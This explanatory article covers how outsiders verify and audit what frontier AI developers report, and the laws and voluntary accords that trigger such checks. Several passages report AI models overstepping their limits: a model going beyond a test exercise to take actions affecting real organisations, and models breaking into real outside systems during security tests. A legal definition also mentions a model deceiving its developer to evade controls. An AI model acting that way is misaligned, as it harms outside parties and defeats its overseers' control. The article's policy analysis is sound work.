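# Independent verification of the information AI developers supply

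## What AI developers report and what it takes to verify it

Independent verification of AI developers' claims means using evidence beyond a developer's own word to check whether what it reports about its AI systems is accurate. The companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run most of the tests on their models and keep the records of how the models behave, so outsiders depend on them for most of what they know. In other industries, outside accountants have long checked company accounts, and outside laboratories have long tested consumer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and other researchers from more than twenty organisations, argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or consumer products do.

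### What developers supply

| Information | What it contains | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | An account, usually published with a new model, of how the model behaves, what risks it poses and how the developer tested it | Researchers, journalists, companies that build products on the model |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test problems that the model solves | Customers who compare models, investors |
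| Safety framework | The developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold | Regulators, legislators |
| Risk report | A written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous the developer's models are | Policymakers, the company's own board, outside reviewers |
| Incident account | What happened when a model caused harm or came close to it | The people affected, regulators, security teams elsewhere |
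| Answers to questions | Replies to regulators, insurers and business customers | Whoever asked |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some of these documents from developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a developer must publish a model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators before deploying it. The safety framework must also cover risks from models used only internally. Developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

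### Three kinds of claim

A claim is a statement by a developer that can be true or false. How an outsider can check it depends on whether it reports a measurement, describes a practice or expresses a judgement.

A measured result is the easiest to check, because someone else can repeat the measurement. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports one from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A tester with the same model, task and settings could run the exercise another 43 times and compare the counts. With so few runs, the first count is consistent with an underlying rate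 anywhere between roughly 11% and 35%, so a second count of six or thirteen would not show that anybody had misreported. An exact repeat would also recreate the danger, because AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which it no longer does as standard.

Checking a statement about a practice means comparing it with records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of logs containing a fourth incident. Staff found those logs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. Anthropic then widened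 the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The error in the July count did not require anyone to lie, and the prospect of an outside reader helped expose it. The larger search is itself a statement about a practice, and the developer's own model did most of the reading. To confirm it, an outsider would have to establish that the 481 million transcripts were the right ones to search, then read a sample of those that Claude had cleared.

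Judgements are harder to verify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from eight numbered claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Neither rerunning a test nor checking company records can establish that by itself. A reviewer has to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, what else could explain the evidence, and what would count as "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the same document, on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, and it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. This access narrowed the disagreement to whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's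 early warning threshold, and METR thought it plausible that they had.

Most judgements rest on claims of the other two types. Anthropic argues in its report, for example, that its safeguards would probably mitigate several sorts of catastrophic harm, and describes in an appendix how it monitors its own use of its models. A reviewer would need records to check that the monitoring runs as described, and measurements to check how often it catches bad behaviour. A reviewer who sees only the written argument can find a gap in the reasoning but has to take such facts on trust. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had this limitation because it was based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

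### Why publication does not settle the matter

One obstacle to readers checking developers' claims themselves is that developers keep many of the relevant details confidential, often with good reason. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists the risks of opening systems to outsiders, who may learn trade secrets, find ways around the controls that prevent misuse, or see personal data. The withheld details can include the facts that would settle a claim. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR about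 much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

The same assessment shows that disclosure would not have been enough for most readers, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it. Even a benchmark score takes some skill to interpret. An accurate score can mislead if the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, or if it left out the results of other tests it ran. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting of AI tests, covers both problems.

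Developers also have an interest in a favourable account. A low risk estimate lets a company release a product sooner, and a high score helps to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also mention groupthink, which requires no bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a group of experts convened by the state's governor, draws a warning from the tobacco industry, where companies managed to "distort public understanding despite available evidence" (quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)).

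There is still a serious case for relying on developers. They know their systems best, and an outsider may need weeks to learn what an engineer on the project could explain in an hour. Governments that write detailed rules too early may also lock in bad ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a response to both problems because it relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies power to verify what they say. Lying to investors, customers or a regulator can also bring developers lawsuits, fines and lost business.

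However, the threat of punishment deters lying only if somebody can detect the lie. ARI expects that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the authorities will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Punishment also does not help with errors that the developer has not noticed, such as the transcripts missing from Anthropic's first search. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them run the tests and write the first account, but a much weaker reason to treat that account as final.

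### Verification, evaluation, audit and internal review

People use the terms "verification" and "evaluation" loosely. Verification means finding out whether a claim is accurate. Evaluation means assessing a system or practice to learn its properties, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. For example, giving a model new hacking tasks to see what it can do is evaluation, while checking whether it achieved the score its developer published is verification.

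An audit is a structured check in which an outside party compares claims or practices with evidence and stated criteria, then reports a conclusion. It often includes both verification and evaluation. An internal review may follow the same steps, but the developer's own staff carry it out, ideally those who did not produce the work under review. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more broadly to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring, so the word in a headline can mean anything from a few days of testing to an examination of a whole company.

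The weight a clean result deserves depends on the check's detection rate, which is the probability that it finds a material error if there is one. The detection rate depends partly on the checker's access. Black-box access lets a checker see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them see its internal workings. Some auditors give their conclusion an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it deserves given what they saw and what they took on trust.

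### Who does the checking

Stein and colleagues group checkers by their relationship to the developer. The developer's own staff have the best access and the least independence. Anthropic's second search of its transcripts was an internal check.

Outsiders whom the developer selects or pays bring a fresh view, but they depend on the company for access and sometimes for income. People in auditing have long debated whether such dependence is tolerable. These outsiders' work is a commissioned audit if it meets the definition above. METR's reviews of the August risk report belong in this group because METR worked by agreement with Anthropic. Most embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices or systems for a time, also belong in it. A developer may also ask an independent expert, such as a biologist, to judge one part of the evidence without running a full audit.

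The remaining checkers are outsiders who do not answer to the developer: public bodies such as AISI, auditors appointed by a public body, and academics or civil society groups working on their own account. They are freer to report bad news, but independence does not guarantee access. An academic with an ordinary customer account, for example, may be fully independent and still unable to see the evidence that matters.

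Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk US industries to find out which auditors suit which tasks. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body assesses the auditors. The researchers recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. They studied how industries have divided the work, but did not measure which arrangement caught more errors.

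### From verifiable claims to audits

The idea of independently verifying AI developers' claims took shape at a workshop in April 2019 and in a paper that followed a year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). By then AI companies had published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. The paper draws a comparison with air passengers, who trust the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe rather than the aircraft manufacturer's publicity. It calls for developers to make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. This standard leaves room for judgement, unlike formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. The paper concedes that some important claims cannot be verified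 at all. One of its ten recommendations was a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits, for which no established techniques existed. It outlines four possible forms: an independent body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, audits wholly within government, private expert organisations, and internal audits with some of the results made public.

Outside testing of AI models began as a voluntary practice. METR, then named ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to lose its special access afterwards, according to the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also began testing models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems which developers then fixed. Making outside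 audits mandatory has proved harder. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required them, according to Lawfare. SB 53 became law the following year and requires substantial disclosure, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that it doesn't require independent audits. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and their assessments were one-off.

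On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. Researchers complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being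 forced. By early December six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

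## When an outside check is required

At the end of 2026, no US law in force required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, but it doesn't take effect until 2028. In the European Union, a voluntary code lists outside evaluation as one of the steps developers can take to show that they comply with binding law. Most other outside checks of frontier models happen because a developer promised or chose to have them.

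Every rule or promise that requires an outside check has a trigger, the event or condition that makes the check due. The trigger may be a new release, an incident, a date, a threshold of size or capability, or a finding that the company's own staff lack the expertise. Even a strict audit standard has no effect if nothing triggers a check.

| Rule | Status | What makes an outside check due | Start |
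|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary route to compliance with binding law | Release of a model with systemic risk, and later events that undermine its risk assessment | Rules apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Law | Some biometric systems and regulated products | August 2026 and August 2027 in the original act; the European Commission has proposed a delay |
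| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Every year, for large frontier developers | January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Law | Nothing; developers disclose their use of outsiders | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Nothing; developers disclose their use of outsiders | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An agreed date for hiring an auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Being one of the largest AI companies | None yet |
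| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on federal departments | A system's likely impact on people | 2019 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law | Use of a hiring algorithm, every year | July 2023 |

### Before a new release

If a check happens before release, the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, relies mainly on this trigger. Its safety chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers can comply with the EU AI Act without signing the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed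 a year later.

A developer that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. Besides running its own tests, it must ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for the systemic risks in question. The Code allows two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the same risk. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment. The developer must also know its workings well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

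- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter for the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely help with a new flagship, which will usually score higher than its predecessor. The developer itself decides whether a model meets the conditions. Any model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference, so the comparison may lead back to a model that no outsider ever evaluated. As a safeguard, the developer must justify its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. The independent experts who chaired the drafting thought the office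 was badly understaffed. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The other exception is for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead, but must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How often developers can use this exception depends on who counts as qualified. The Code requires expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. Almost a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting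 experts to a workshop on what these requirements should mean in practice.

Launch schedules make this requirement harder to meet. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited time, access and information. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations, but leaves room for shorter ones.

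In the United States, releasing a model triggers disclosure requirements. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares California's SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but neither requires an audit. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but they decide how much to promise in them.

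There is also a voluntary federal check before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Outsiders cannot easily tell what that examination involves. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still urged the White House to publish the framework.

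Even a thorough check before release misses what happens earlier, while a developer tests a model or uses it internally. The Claude break-ins described above occurred during security tests. For internal use, the EU Code provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at points the developer chooses, such as a stage of training, and these need not involve outsiders. Illinois will require large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months, but the developers will write the summaries themselves.

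### After an incident or a major change

A model can also become more dangerous after release if its developer gives it new tools or trains it further, or if users find a way around its safeguards. Requiring a check after an incident directs attention to a problem that has already appeared, and incidents often create the political will for checks. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face with making the need for safeguards widely known.

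Under the EU Code, a developer must repeat its full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, materially changed capabilities and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Outside evaluation is part of the full assessment, so the developer must bring evaluators back unless an exception applies or their earlier work still holds. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. After an incident, it only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time".

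The American state laws require developers to report incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general must review the reports, but the reporting rules do not provide for an independent investigator to check the developer's account.

The definition of an incident also determines how much these rules catch. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, counts four things as a critical safety incident:

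- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

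Break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify unless someone was physically harmed or the model had deceived its developer. The EU Code is broader. It requires a developer to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It also covers near misses, which can prompt a reassessment.

Neither approach helps with an incident that nobody notices. The developer holds the logs, so it is usually the first to learn of an incident and sometimes the only party that could. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an entire break-in, and no incident rule could have triggered a check of that break-in until somebody found the logs of it.

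### On a fixed date

From January 1, 2028, SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, even when nobody suspects a problem. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

The Illinois compliance audit covers one section of the act, which requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and issue a transparency report with each new model. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the company's public claims were accurate as well as whether it followed its procedures.

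The audit still has a limited scope. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", on any material deviations and on the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

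Frontier models also change more often than once a year. If a developer releases a model in February, replaces it in October and has its audit in December, the auditor may discover that the company skipped a promised safety assessment only after customers have used the model for eight months. A known audit date also gives a company time to put its records in order. This can improve the records, but it can make them look better than the company's practice was during the year.

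The EU Code uses a shorter interval for a developer's most capable models. The developer must update those models' risk reports at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. The Code also requires a yearly review of whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it, but the developer can do this review alone.

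### Above a threshold

Thresholds decide which developers and models the other triggers apply to. Illinois, California and New York all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies an expensive duty, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. It also applies with a delay. A developer that first exceeds $500 million in 2029 will become "large" at the start of 2030, and Illinois will give it until about April to retain an auditor.

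Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafting chairs had assumed the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed this threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability.

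A capability threshold is closer to what matters, but somebody has to decide whether a model has reached it. The developer usually measures first and has a commercial reason to conclude that the model has not. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model had reached Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If an outside check begins only after the developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders may never get to examine the developer's conclusion that a model has not crossed it.

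Another approach is to base the requirement on what a system will be used for. Article 43 of the EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems. Companies that supply such systems for recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Suppliers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same only if they have applied the official technical standards in full. If they have not, or if no such standards exist, they must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment that the product already needs. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

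Under the original act, these duties would start on August 2, 2026, or on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more outside review for systems with greater impact. It covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a visa. The department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Level I systems, whose effects are minor and easy to reverse, need no peer review. At levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, who may come from a university, another government body, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. At level IV, where the impact is very high and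 irreversible, it must consult at least two. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary.

Under Canada's directive, the level of review depends on a system's impact score, and a large computing budget does not by itself trigger outside review. The rule has the same weakness as capability thresholds, because the department scores its own system. However, the department must publish its impact assessment, so outsiders can at least dispute the score. The directive covers government users of AI and places no duty on the companies that develop frontier models.

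### When in-house expertise falls short

The EU Code requires developers to protect their models against theft, including by staff and by the models themselves, and to obtain assurance that the protection works. If a developer's internal expertise is inadequate, the Code calls for regular security reviews by an independent outside party.

This puts outside specialists where they can add most, and saves a company with an excellent security team from paying for a review it may not need. But the company itself decides whether its expertise is adequate. A weak team will find it hard to recognise what it does not know, and managers who want to avoid a review have little reason to question the team's expertise. For teams that evaluate models, the Code gives indicative qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, but it has no comparable list for judging the expertise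 behind a security review.

Other parts of the Code may expose the problem indirectly. The Code calls for frequent red-teaming, in which people attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, and for bug bounties, which pay members of the public who report flaws. If outsiders keep finding serious flaws that the security team missed, the company will struggle to argue that its expertise is adequate, but someone still has to conclude that it isn't.

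### The White House accord and bills in Congress

The elements of the accord of September 29, 2026 are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

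The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan, each company has now agreed that by December 31, 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

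An auditor needs criteria to judge a company against, but the deadline for hiring one falls a month before the deadline for the internal standards. The early work could still be useful if auditors help find gaps in the draft standards. However, a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined anything. Developers outside the six, including Microsoft and Amazon, have no obligations under the accord.

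The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits, on September 15, 2026. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind. The bill was then before Congress, and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. According to EY, a discussion draft from two House members, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also includes mandatory third-party audits.

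The administration has been wary of mandates. Its March 2026 legislative framework followed an order to keep federal rules "minimally burdensome". Latham & Watkins describe the administration as hesitant to impose prescriptive regulation, though increasingly willing to engage with frontier AI.

Some states are preparing for audits without requiring them. The Transparency Coalition reports that California has passed two such laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. These measures could make it harder for developers to say that no qualified auditor exists.

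### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, companies judge for themselves whether the audit requirement applies to them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

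The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score along with other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone.

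*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied the results by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and the required notices from 13. These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law, because a company with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might be ignoring them. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no duty under it.

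Nearly all the published audits reported favourable impact ratios, above the 0.8 used as a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that saw a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, and the result would then not be published. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

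The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city department in charge relied largely on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Job applicants rarely know how an employer has ranked them, so they have little basis for a complaint. When the auditors made test calls about hiring algorithms to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The sample is small, and the auditors had not established a violation in each case. Even so, the difference suggests that the department missed much of what a closer review would have found.

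The frontier AI rules leave developers less room to exempt themselves quietly. Illinois bases its requirement on revenue and computing power, which are easier to check than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Under the EU Code, a developer that skips outside evaluation has to give the AI Office its reasons, so the office can tell a claimed exemption from a missing evaluation. The public may not be able to tell, because a model that counts as similarly safe or safer is also exempt from the Code's requirement to publish a summary of its risk report. An outside reader is then in much the same position as the students who searched employers' websites in New York.

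## How outside audits relate to a developer's internal review

A developer's own staff have usually checked its work before an outside auditor arrives. The auditor must decide which of their findings to accept, which to retest and what to examine from scratch. Auditors have limited time, so repeating sound work is wasteful, but an auditor who accepts the whole internal review without testing any of it has approved the work without adding any evidence.

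### What internal reviewers can and cannot do

Internal reviewers can start while a model is still in training, when changes are easy to make. They can also read trade secrets without sending them outside the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that in-house reviewers learn how safety processes work in practice and can track whether teams fix the problems they find. The same paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an outside review that takes months to arrange may cover a model the developer has already replaced.

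Some facts are also hard to gather from outside. Sam Bowman, who led the work on a 2025 Anthropic risk report discussed below, described that work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman 2025). His team spent most of several months talking to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if a model misbehaved, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Bowman mentioned a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to serious harm the team was studying.

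Internal reviewers are exposed to the groupthink and launch pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe. If everyone in a company believes that a training method has no side effects, a reviewer has little reason to ask about them. A reviewer who insists on delaying a launch also holds up people who may influence the reviewer's next promotion. Even an excellent internal review has limited value to outsiders, because they cannot easily tell it from a poor one.

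### An internal audit function that reports to the board

An internal review can be a one-off check by whichever colleagues have the skills. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work, without running them itself. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies, but no frontier AI developer seemed to have one when Schuett wrote the paper.

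Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell a product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and security, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both. The safety-monitoring teams that six companies promised under the White House accord would probably count as second line.

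Schuett argues that internal audit should report directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, and stay independent of senior management. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the risks. The board could easily lose this second opinion if the executives who want to release a model could also cancel the audit or cut the auditors' pay. The EU Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the work.

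Gomez and colleagues divide that work into three levels:

- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should, and whether safeguards block harmful outputs. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and quickly goes out of date.
- **The surrounding systems:** access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills, and their findings last longer.
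- **Governance:** who decides on a release, what they know and whether they follow the company's policy. These audits are the cheapest, but they can miss technical failures.

Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies that could have satisfied a governance audit. But it had not patched a known vulnerability, which attackers exploited.

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This arrangement, called co-sourcing, lets the company keep its most sensitive material in-house while filling gaps in expertise. The result is still an internal audit, because the specialist follows the company's plan and the company's head of audit is responsible for the conclusions.

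An internal audit function can also fail. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Internal audit slows decisions as well, although a delay may benefit the company if it prevents a bad release. Schuett therefore recommends outside auditors as a complement to internal audit.

### Repeating, testing and extending internal work

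An outside auditor can repeat a developer's internal review, test whether it was sound, or cover what it left out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) has a roughly similar classification. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, so its report reflects the practices and interests of the companies under review.

Repeating a test and checking its soundness are both "confirmatory" assessments, because the outside auditor works with the developer's own methods. If a developer reports that its model falls just below a danger threshold for automated AI research, the auditor could rerun the tests behind that result and might find a scoring error, or find that a small change in wording moves the score over the threshold.

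A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. A model might do well on questions about pathogens because it knows general microbiology, and its score would then be weak evidence of its ability to help someone make a weapon. To find such a flaw, an outsider has to examine the design of the test and the reasoning from its results to the safety claim. Repeating the test is still necessary, because examining the design alone can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran it.

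A "robustness" assessment uses methods the outsider chooses. If a developer has tested its safeguards with a fixed list of harmful requests, an outside team might spend two weeks trying to get around the safeguards by any means. This can uncover problems the developer never thought to look for. The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise or labour the developer lacks, for instance by designing a test in a classified field. Like a robustness assessment, supplementation can fill gaps in internal work, but it does not necessarily check any claim.

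The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near one might also benefit from robustness assessments. Like a capability trigger, this approach depends on the developer's own measurement. If the developer's methods systematically understate what a model can do, the model will receive only targeted confirmation, which uses those same methods. Even a brief robustness assessment of an apparently safe model would reduce this risk.

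### When an auditor may rely on internal work

Financial auditors face the same choice when a company has its own internal auditors. International Standard on Auditing 610, part of a set of standards in use in many countries, allows them to rely on internal auditors' work only after judging three things:

- **Objectivity:** whether the internal auditors' position in the company, and its policies, protect them from pressure and conflicts of interest.
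- **Competence:** whether they have the skills, training and resources for the work.
- **Method:** whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

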